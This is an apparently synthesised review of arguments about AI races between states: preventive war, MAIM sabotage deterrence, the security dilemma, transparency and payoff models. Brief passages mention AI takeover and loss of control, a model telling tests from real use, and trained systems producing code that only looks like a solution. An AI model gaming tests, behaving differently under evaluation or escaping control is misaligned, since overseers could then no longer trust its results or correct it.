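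The expected shift in power also depends on how quickly AI spreads after its invention. If armies and companies take many years to adopt it, a laggard has time to catch up, and Clark concludes that the danger of preventive attack would fall. A forecast that gives only the date of AGI leaves out this delay, so it could make the shift seem more sudden than it would be.

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching or what it would do. Enthusiasts have suggested that AGI could provide irresistible cyberweapons or a defence against nuclear missiles. Fearon, in another chapter of the collection, doubts that it would overturn nuclear deterrence, but a leader who expected it to could still order an attack.

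*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's policy exercises who thought AGI would give its first developer an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This is some evidence that such beliefs affect what people recommend, but leaders who had to bear the consequences might be more cautious than participants in an exercise. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. He adds that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it, because dramatic predictions attract investment.

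China might have no interest in attacking even if it expected to lose the race. Mueller suggests that it could follow a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies develop AGI, stealing or copying the results, and putting them to better use. Attacking American laboratories would destroy what it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into homegrown and derived parts, and a larger derived part would give China more to lose from sabotage.

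The strategy makes sense only if copying continues to work. A forecast that China would remain a few months behind might reassure its leaders, while a forecast that self-improving AI would soon put the United States out of reach would give them a reason to consider other options. An American policy to prevent espionage and distillation could have a similar effect, even if it protected the lead.

The problem is weaker between companies. Mueller says most of his analysis also applies to AI companies attacking their commercial rivals. But a company that sabotaged a competitor could face prosecution, and the competitor would not need to retaliate by itself. Companies matter more as targets than as attackers, because private firms own most of the American infrastructure a foreign government might attack, and they may resist paying to protect it.

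### Sabotage as a deterrent

The threat of preventive attack can also be a reason to let rivals see more. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, a state would be in danger whether the rival lost control of the system or kept control and used it to dominate others. They therefore expect states to try to disable a rival's project before it succeeds.

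If every state expected this response, none would have much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, states deter each other by threatening to ruin a project before it succeeds, rather than by threatening to retaliate after an attack as nuclear powers do. This resembles Debs and Monteiro's case of perfect visibility, in which a state does not arm because it knows its rival would notice and attack.

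*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible responses that escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It says that the arrangement could be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Each side would have to detect a dangerous project early enough to stop it, and distinguish it from ordinary uses of computing power, such as running a chatbot for millions of customers.

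Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states watch each other's computing power, chips, data centres and leading scientists, partly through espionage. They also recommend clearer communication, AI-assisted verification, and data centres in remote places where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring would not show rivals enough about each other's progress. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms can produce a breakthrough without much new hardware. This is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. AI progress might also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or take place in too many laboratories for them to watch. A spy with enough access to measure a rival's progress could also steal its methods,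 so the rival may treat monitoring as part of the race.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous. In one of the essay's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence and attacks. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China wins the race. MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, but the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to hide it, which could make such mistakes more likely.

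Other critics doubt that a state could carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage of one important project would be easier but might only delay it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM would become unstable if covert sabotage stopped working. States would then have to choose between attacking openly and letting the rival finish.

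It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says there is no obvious threshold. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that proposals to stop dangerous AI by force assume there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt soon enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. An early threshold would be safer, but it might cover so much ordinary research that states would not enforce it. A later one would be easier to justify, but a fast-moving project might pass it before anyone could respond.

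Mueller argues that the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because that state may be willing to sacrifice its own weaker AI project to stop its rival's stronger one. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse than equivalent sabotage, which would increase the danger of war. The leader would also have to identify the attacker, which may be hard if the attack is small and covert.

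*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM published by AI Frontiers, replies that the race to superintelligence would create incentives for conflict whether or not governments adopted the framework. It argues that stabilising measures could turn a dangerous impulse to sabotage into a system of deterrence. This is a good answer to critics who say MAIM would create the temptation to attack, but it does not solve the problem of false alarms. If states are going to consider sabotage anyway, they need even more to be able to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

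*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND proposal from April 2026, relies less on seeing what a rival is doing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race develops, so officials would not need to identify when a rival crosses a threshold. A state that spread its computing across many well-protected sites would also give its rivals less reason to think sabotage would work.

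Resilience conflicts with MAIM, however, because MAIM keeps states from racing by leaving their AI projects open to attack. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximise both protection and the vulnerability that might reassure its rival. Openness about AI development creates a similar conflict, because it may make rivals less suspicious of a state's intentions but may also show them how to attack it.

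### Does an uncertain date make attack less likely?

Doubt about whether a breakthrough is coming can prevent an attack or provoke one. In the earlier example, a breakthrough would cut a state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 10%. If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, the state's decision whether to attack now depends on how likely it thinks the breakthrough is. At a 25% chance, the expected fall is 10 points instead of 40, and attacking is worthwhile only if war would destroy less than about 9% of the value, so the state holds back. With a perfect forecast, it would attack whenever the forecast confirmed the breakthrough, and the chance of war would rise from zero to 25%.

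If the state instead already thinks the breakthrough is 75% likely, the expected fall is 30 points. Attacking is then worthwhile if the losses from war are below about 23%, so the state attacks. A perfect forecast would prevent the war in the quarter of cases where no breakthrough was coming. Better information makes attack more likely when leaders doubt that a breakthrough is near, and less likely when they are already alarmed enough to fight.

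Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, describe a situation closer to the first case. They expect gaps between the major powers to be short and the size and duration of any lead to be quite uncertain, which they think will discourage drastic action. AI Frontiers' essay on observability warns instead that a superpower that fears its rival may be on the verge of superintelligence might attack before it had clear evidence, because it could survive the consequences of a mistaken attack but might not survive missing a real breakthrough. Each side might then fear that the other was about to strike, as in Schelling's example.

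A reliable date has another advantage if the state can postpone its decision. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely in each of the next five years. An alarmed government that waited one year would accept a 20% chance of being too late. If it knew the breakthrough was four years away, it could safely wait for three and use the time to negotiate or see whether the rival's project failed. The rivalry might also ease. Mueller expects both the United States and China to change leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before either has AGI.

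## The view that uncertainty about rivals is the greater danger

Vaynman and Volpe expect uncertainty about AI to discourage drastic action. But many scholars of international relations have worried that a government unable to tell what its rival is doing may prepare for the worst, and frighten the rival into doing the same. If these scholars are right, clearer forecasts would often calm a race between states.

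### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis showed how the security dilemma can make enemies of states that only want to keep what they have. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could threaten Germany's colonies and trade. British leaders often overlooked this threat and complained that Germany's new navy could only be an offensive weapon.

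Governments make the problem worse when they assume others can see their good intentions. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience. Planners can also forget that restraint is possible. A British army memo of 1903 covered the effects near the Persian–Afghan border if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, or if both did. It favoured building, but did not mention the case in which neither country built one.

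According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look the same. European leaders before 1914 believed both were true. When the preparations look different, peaceful states can recognise each other and can identify an aggressor from what it buys.

AI does badly on the second count because, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attack, but a government that expects AI to favour attack could easily think it is in Jervis's most dangerous situation.

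An estimate that a rival is three months behind would do little to reassure such a government, because it shows how capable the rival's AI is but not what the rival intends to do with it. Jervis had more hope for inspections, at least where each side is willing to cooperate if the other does. Inspectors could relieve immediate fears and warn of new dangers, though they couldn't guarantee that a peaceful government would stay peaceful.

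Fear can spread even when hostile governments are rare. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but who would each arm if they expected the other to. There is a small chance that a player will arm regardless, and neither player knows the other's type.

Suppose 5% of governments always arm. Another 10% arm if they see at least a 5% chance that their rival will, a further 15% arm at a 15% chance, 30% at a 30% chance, and the remaining 40% at a 60% chance. The most nervous group arms because of the hostile 5%, which raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 15%. The next group then arms, and so on until every government has armed. Yet in about 90% of pairs, both governments would have preferred restraint. They might still avoid the arms race by telling each other what they intend or, if each could watch the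 other closely enough, by waiting to see what the other does.

*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* reports some statistical evidence that arms races are most likely when rivals have something important to compete over and are highly uncertain about each other, as in territorial disputes or soon after a new leader takes office. A change of leader mostly creates doubt about a country's intentions, since it doesn't immediately change the country's weapons. The finding is therefore better evidence for the value of understanding a rival's aims than for measuring its capabilities.

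### The case for a fast and visible race

Sarah Kreps applies the security dilemma to artificial general intelligence in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Following Jervis, she argues that states assume the worst when they cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive. She therefore thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", a long period in which everyone expects transformative AI but nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

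Kreps and AI Frontiers' essay on observability both point out that outsiders cannot easily see AI progress. Kreps adds that companies do most of the leading work, on timetables that may differ from their governments'. A foreign government could mistake a commercial decision for a national one and respond to a threat that nobody intended.

Kreps proposes getting through this period faster and in view of others. She assumes moderate transparency, in which the main governments and companies can see signs of progress such as published evaluations, the scale of training and the amount of computing power in use. Developers could still keep their designs and training data secret. Her argument that a fast race would be calming depends on this transparency.

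Kreps also hopes AGI itself would reduce misunderstandings. A government could use it to simulate the economic effects of sanctions, or how a rival might interpret a blockade. Countries and companies would build their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them and reporting the results. If rivals' simulations produced even roughly similar results, their diplomats would have a shared starting point. She acknowledges that such systems could also reinforce mistaken assumptions, especially if leaders treated the results as neutral truth.

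Getting states to be this open is difficult because a state that discloses its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not. Kreps suggests that China might see secrecy as a way to keep an early lead. She proposes that states become more transparent through a series of small, verifiable steps. For a similar reason, Jervis recommended dividing large bargains into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once.

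Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself a danger. He argues that competition leads developers to cut corners, and that governments would have too little time to adapt. During the Cold War, the superpowers needed years of diplomacy, military contact and strategic thinking to reach a fairly stable nuclear balance. They set up a hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how easily they could miscalculate. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before people understand what is happening.

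Brundage wants independent auditors to check that developers meet common safety standards, so he does not object to transparency. His disagreement with Kreps is mainly about speed, and Powell's finding that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones supports him. Fast progress also makes intelligence go out of date sooner. An assessment that takes three months to prepare may be useful when the leaders change places every few years, but not every few months.

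Kreps and Brundage also expected different timetables. In September 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, shortening it would help less, and the more useful part of Kreps's argument is the case for openness.

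### Why states keep each other guessing

Governments may choose to conceal their exact strength even though doing so makes war more likely. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, start with two states that have no secrets from each other. Each invests in its military, and then they bargain and go to war if they fail to agree. In a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength.

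If each side expected the other to be heavily armed and to settle peacefully, either could secretly spend less on weapons and still get the same terms. If each expected the other to be lightly armed, either could secretly build more weapons and demand a better deal. Neither expectation can last, so both sides' strength has to be unpredictable, and sometimes one will demand more than the other is willing to give.

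Plans that rely on rivals to report their own progress honestly are therefore likely to disappoint. An outside forecast is more valuable here because it can supply facts the rival would never volunteer. The rival can still try to mislead the forecasters, for example by holding back its best models or hiding its chip purchases. A successful forecast may also be hard to repeat, since a rival that learns which clues gave it away will probably conceal them next time.

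Secrecy can also reduce the incentive to arm. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about it because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) calls this "deterrence by doubt". In its model, a small state may try to acquire advanced weapons, and a large power then decides whether to attack it. The large power's leader may be a dove, who never wants to attack; a hawk, who always does; or an opportunist, who wants to attack only if the small state is unarmed.

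Suppose the three types of leader are equally likely. The small state would lose 100 in an attack if it were unarmed and 80 if it were armed, and the weapons cost 10. If inspectors reveal everything, arming deters the opportunist, which cuts the chance of attack from two thirds to one third and the expected loss from 67 to 27. The small state will therefore want to arm. If nobody can tell whether it is armed, arming doesn't change the chance of attack and reduces the expected loss by only 7 to 13, so the state may decide not to arm.

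This ambiguity can also benefit the large power, because it is less likely to face an armed opponent. But its leader will sometimes attack a state that turns out to have weapons. An opportunist would prefer inspections if weapons are so cheap that the small state would probably get them anyway, or so expensive that it wouldn't buy them even if everyone could see that it was defenceless.

An outside forecast is like an inspection that the small state can't refuse, though it is less reliable. If a forecast exposed a country's weakness in AI, a government that had been content to bluff could start a serious programme. This is less of a concern with China or the leading American companies, which are already investing heavily and would probably continue whether or not others could see how far behind they were.

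Debs and Monteiro found that visibility stops states from arming in a model where a rival can attack before the weapons are ready. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors arrive after a small state has acquired its weapons, when revealing them can deter an attack. If AI works similarly, early warning of a project could discourage it, while proof that a powerful system already exists would mainly help its owner.

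### Publishing what AI models can do

People who work on AI safety had a similar argument in 2023, when some worried that publishing detailed tests of AI models would attract money and speed up progress. Paul Christiano replied in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the benefits probably outweighed this risk. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tested models for dangerous abilities.

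Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on precautions. A company deciding how well to guard a model against theft, for instance, must consider what a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer might wrongly believe its model could not tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and thought clearer evidence would make reckless policies harder to defend. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

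Christiano thought those downsides were small, partly because the people pushing AI forward already knew the models well from working with them, so published tests would mostly inform outsiders. He also thought extra investment now would use up some of the easy improvements and slow progress later. He guessed that if better language model agents, which use a model to carry out tasks step by step, sped up AI by a day now, they might delay later progress by half a day. Since he thought an extra day would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, the later delay would roughly make up for the day lost now.

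The main objection in the comments was to Christiano's view that these agents were unusually safe because they worked through steps that people could read and understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected developers to train agents on whole tasks instead, which would make them harder to check. Habryka's prediction has held up better. By 2025, Brundage was describing systems that learned to reason by trial and error and sometimes produced code that only looked like a solution. Still, Habryka agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, and Christiano said his case for sharing it did not depend on agents being safe.

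Another commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on ARC's tests, and proposed publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model. Someone replied that ARC Evals had already done something similar by reporting only how many of the agents had completed each task. A report of this kind shows governments what AI can do but gives little information about who is ahead. It could therefore provide most of the benefits Christiano described without revealing to any company that a rival was close behind.

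Official practice has since become less cautious. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute, now called CAISI, named DeepSeek V4 Pro in an evaluation and estimated how many months behind it was. A later reviewer of Christiano's post thought test results were good to share but techniques for training the underlying models were not. Withholding techniques helps prevent rivals from copying each other, but they can still react to a published ranking. Christiano considered how information affects AI progress as a whole, so his estimate of the benefits doesn't show how a particular company or government would respond to news of a close competitor.

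### Guarding against an exaggerated rival

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that the United States spend heavily on intelligence about China if it ever takes over AGI development and runs it as a single project. Her reason is that American leaders who wrongly believed they were in a close race might accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Some Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that similar mistaken fears had affected their own work.

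The analysts would work in a separate organisation from the people building AGI, because those people could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. The analysts would estimate how much electricity Chinese data centres use, track whether export controls and smuggling were changing the supply of chips, and keep lists of the most important organisations and researchers. Independent research groups could do some of this with public information.

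Hastings-Woodhouse points to the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 as a warning. Commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. Such a forecast might have prevented some of the panic. The same evidence could still have supported a competitive policy, since several analysts saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten export controls.

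The proposal is most useful if governments tend to overestimate their rivals. An honest intelligence service will sometimes report that the rival is closer than anyone thought, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that this could make the leader less careful. The project Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would at least give the leader another option by preparing for a pause, in which the United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally provide verifiable evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. The analysts could then watch for signs that China was willing to stop too.

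### When openness makes a crisis worse

More information can also make a rival harder to understand. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999) that openness sometimes aggravates international crises. An open society produces so many speeches, debates and news reports that foreign officials may struggle to tell which ones reflect government policy. Belligerent statements tend to get more attention than conciliatory ones, and officials who already expect hostility can always find evidence of it. Publicity can also disrupt the quiet negotiations that might resolve a crisis.

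The American debate about AI could easily mislead a foreign government about how far American AI has advanced. In the same week, a Chinese analyst can read executives' promises of superintelligence, politicians' demands to beat China and researchers' appeals to slow down. A good forecast could help by separating actual progress from boasting, but only if Beijing trusted its source. Chinese officials might regard a forecast from Washington as another political statement.

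Dan Lindley was more hopeful in *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), which examined United Nations peacekeeping, arms control and European diplomacy after Napoleon. He found that UN monitors in buffer zones found it surprisingly hard to make adversaries more transparent to each other. A likely reason is that armies facing each other across a line already watch each other closely. UN missions helping to rebuild countries had more success, because they could refute dangerous rumours with accurate information.

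Lindley's findings suggest that a forecast of AI progress will help most where it corrects a specific false belief, such as a rumour that a rival is about to finish a secret project. It will help less where both sides already know the facts and their interests really conflict. The comparison with peacekeeping is limited because peacekeepers usually work with the consent of both sides and can answer a rumour on the spot, while an intelligence agency may have to protect its sources.

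Some uncertainty may be worth keeping. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay from Eric Drexler's newsletter, argues that no country can now be confident of winning, because nobody knows which technical advances will come next, how they will perform in war or what an adversary has already stolen. This gives every side a reason to cooperate. If it became clear who would win, the losing side might believe its existence was at stake and take extreme measures, possibly including using nuclear weapons. The essay therefore recommends that rivals verify the limits on each other's weapons while keeping the technical details secret.

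Jervis made a similar point about the 1950s, when both superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could destroy. He thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this vulnerability, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. But their later understanding of it was also one reason they replaced these weapons with less vulnerable ones.

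## The view that what matters is how governments understand the stakes

In Jervis's example, leaders learned about a danger both superpowers shared rather than about who had more bombers. Some writers on AI think this kind of knowledge will influence governments more than any estimate of a rival's position. In their view, a government decides whether to race mainly by asking what advanced AI would be worth to the winner and how likely the winner is to lose control of it.

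### How beliefs about the prize change the choice

Suppose a government learns that its rival is only three months behind, so each side would have an even chance of winning a race to superintelligence. Winning and keeping control is worth 100 to the government. Losing the race or suffering an AI disaster is worth 0. If neither side builds superintelligence, life goes on much as before, which is worth 60. The table gives the government's expected payoff if it believes the prize is safe (the winner will certainly keep control) and if it believes the prize is dangerous (the winner has a 60% chance of losing control).

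| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 60 under either belief | 0 under either belief |
| **Government races** | 100 if safe, 40 if dangerous | 50 if safe, 20 if dangerous |

A government that thinks the prize is safe does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival reasons in the same way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 50 when they could have had 60 by both holding back. A government that thinks the prize is dangerous does better by holding back if its rival does too, but by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

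In this example, news about position makes less difference. If the rival were eighteen months behind and the government expected to win 90% of the time when both raced, the payoff in the bottom-right cell would rise to 90 under the first belief and 36 under the second. The government would still race under the first belief and prefer mutual restraint under the second, though it would now want to be 64% sure that its rival would also show restraint.

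The example assumes that a side that races alone always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be far larger. If that loss is more than about 5.7, even a state certain to win the race would expect to lose more than it gained by racing.

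When both states think losing control of AI would be harmful enough, both pause without having to trust each other. When they think it would do little harm, both race, most readily when they are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide the winner. If one state has a large lead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. The states' relative positions therefore still matter, but how much harm they expect from losing control can matter more.

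Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more inclined to race when confident that superintelligence is possible. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more situations. A forecast that superintelligence is both achievable and dangerous would thus give a government a new reason to race and a new reason to stop.

### Why winning might be self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should also think the race is extremely dangerous. They begin by assuming, as they say the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

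If both assumptions are true, a race could easily lead to a preventive war. A state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to work in secret, but such large data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rival might refrain from attacking because it expected to win the race, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

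A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, because a system that could overpower every army could also overpower its owner. To give a decisive advantage, the system would have to improve faster than rivals could follow, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. They could use it to stage a coup, so an American victory might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

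Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

That low threshold depends on how bad they assume a race would be. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and they describe a case in which a state would still build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. Building the system is then the smaller risk. The decision could reverse if Washington learned that its own chance of losing control was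 really 30%, or if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%.

The argument about coups also applies better to countries than to their leaders, since a president who expected to control the system might see concentrated power as a reason to build it. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which seems doubtful when commercial companies do most of the leading work.

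*Against racing to AGI* arrives at a trust dilemma by changing one payoff at a time. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less power than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
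| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the second row include AI takeover, deliberate misuse, war and the breakdown of social systems that cannot adapt fast enough. Racing would also weaken the safety research that might prevent some of them. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped.

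Yet the second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, so making a government more afraid of a mutual race would not be enough to stop it from racing. The government would also have to expect less from racing alone, or more from cooperation. The numbers may understate the case for restraint, because a state that races alone still gets its full reward of 4 after the dangers are added, although AI takeover would threaten that state too.

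The last row depends on whether rivals can make cooperation work. In every row, a state whose rival is certain to race does better by racing too. *Against racing to AGI* takes no stand on what a state should do in that position, partly because extinction might be much worse than losing to a rival. It argues that such certainty is unrealistic, since a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

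### What a lead in AI could win

Nuclear weapons are one of the best reasons to doubt that the winner of an AI race would gain much power over its rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even superintelligence would be unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another.

Before nuclear weapons, a state could usually devastate an enemy's cities only after defeating its army. Now a much weaker state can threaten those cities directly. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it make North Korea disarm. By the same logic, a country that grew enormously rich through AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

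AI would change this only if it made possible either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The target could make this harder by deploying decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the target could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

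A government that accepted this argument would put a lower value on winning. If the prize in the first example were worth 50 instead of 100, a state that raced alone would get less than the 60 it would get from mutual restraint, even if it did not fear losing control. An accurate forecast of the stakes would then make the race less intense, because leaders would see that they had less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing.

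Katzke and Futerman assume that AI can give a decisive advantage, and Fearon rejects this, but a government could use both arguments against racing. If AI can give a decisive advantage, racing for it is extremely dangerous, and if it can't, winning is worth much less. Together, these arguments are weakest if AI gives a moderate advantage. Fearon accepts, for example, that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Governments might compete hard for gains of that size without expecting to dominate anyone.

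His reassurance also covers only defeat by a rival, since he says he has no considered view on whether AI might escape human control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects to his doubts about whether superintelligence is worth defining, arguing that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. It adds that leaders who wrongly feared a disarming strike might still be quick to fire in a crisis.

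Forecasters may not be able to settle whether AI would defeat nuclear deterrence. Nobody has data on disarming strikes between nuclear powers, and Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate their chance of success. A government can roughly check an estimate of its rival's position when the rival releases its next model, but it has no safe way to check a forecast about deterrence.

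Companies don't use military force against each other, so Fearon's argument and Katzke and Futerman's warning about war have little to do with competition between companies. The danger of losing control, however, applies to both companies and states.

### The case for racing despite the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous but thinks the United States should race to build it anyway. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argues that superintelligence would give its owners a military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons, and that China could still build it first. In his view, a "healthy lead" would give the United States time to work on safety when AI began to improve itself rapidly. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

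As in the 2013 race model, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, so the plan is much more attractive with a lead of eighteen months than with three months. It also requires a leader willing to use up its lead on those precautions.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out how much else would have to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence rather than start a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. American leaders would also have to want a safety regime, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would act as its designers intended.

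Other critics say Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he forecasts. Once officials see AI as a matter of national survival, they can justify extraordinary measures and dismiss any proposal to slow down. By one count, the essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and they present China as a greater threat than AI. If Chinese leaders conclude from such writing that the United States is racing, they have a reason to race too. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even if nobody was racing yet.

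The evidence for this effect is mixed. In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The timing fits the criticism, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei made similar arguments that year, so it is hard to know how much influence Aschenbrenner had. Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States had almost entirely constructed the story that China was racing to superintelligence.

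But official talk and policy have not always matched. Donald Trump declared in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration loosened export controls to allow sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that put winning a race first would probably have blocked those sales.

The criticism is strongest if China would not otherwise have raced. If Chinese leaders would have adopted the same view of superintelligence from their own engineers, American silence would only have delayed the race. But a delay could still be useful if it gave researchers more time to work on safety.

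### Is partial awareness the worst case?

Some safety advocates think the most dangerous government is one that understands the power of AI but not its dangers. A government that expects little from advanced AI has no strong reason to race for it, and may slow the industry down over ordinary concerns such as job losses, fraud or children's safety. If the government comes to expect enormous power from AI and thinks it can control the technology, it may override those concerns in the name of national security. If it then concludes that the winner would probably lose control of the AI, it may hold back again.

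In the first example, suppose that the value the government puts on racing alone goes from 50 to 100 and then down to 40 as its understanding grows. Mutual restraint is worth 60 throughout. The government would want to race against a rival that was holding back only in the middle stage.

A government could easily get stuck there, because power is easier to demonstrate than danger. Officials can watch a model write software or find security flaws. But as *Against racing to AGI* notes, nobody can have decisive evidence about how hard the most dangerous AI would be to control until sufficiently capable systems exist. A government that never reaches the middle stage may be less likely to start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will see less reason for a preventive attack, though they may also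 underestimate the danger of AI escaping control.

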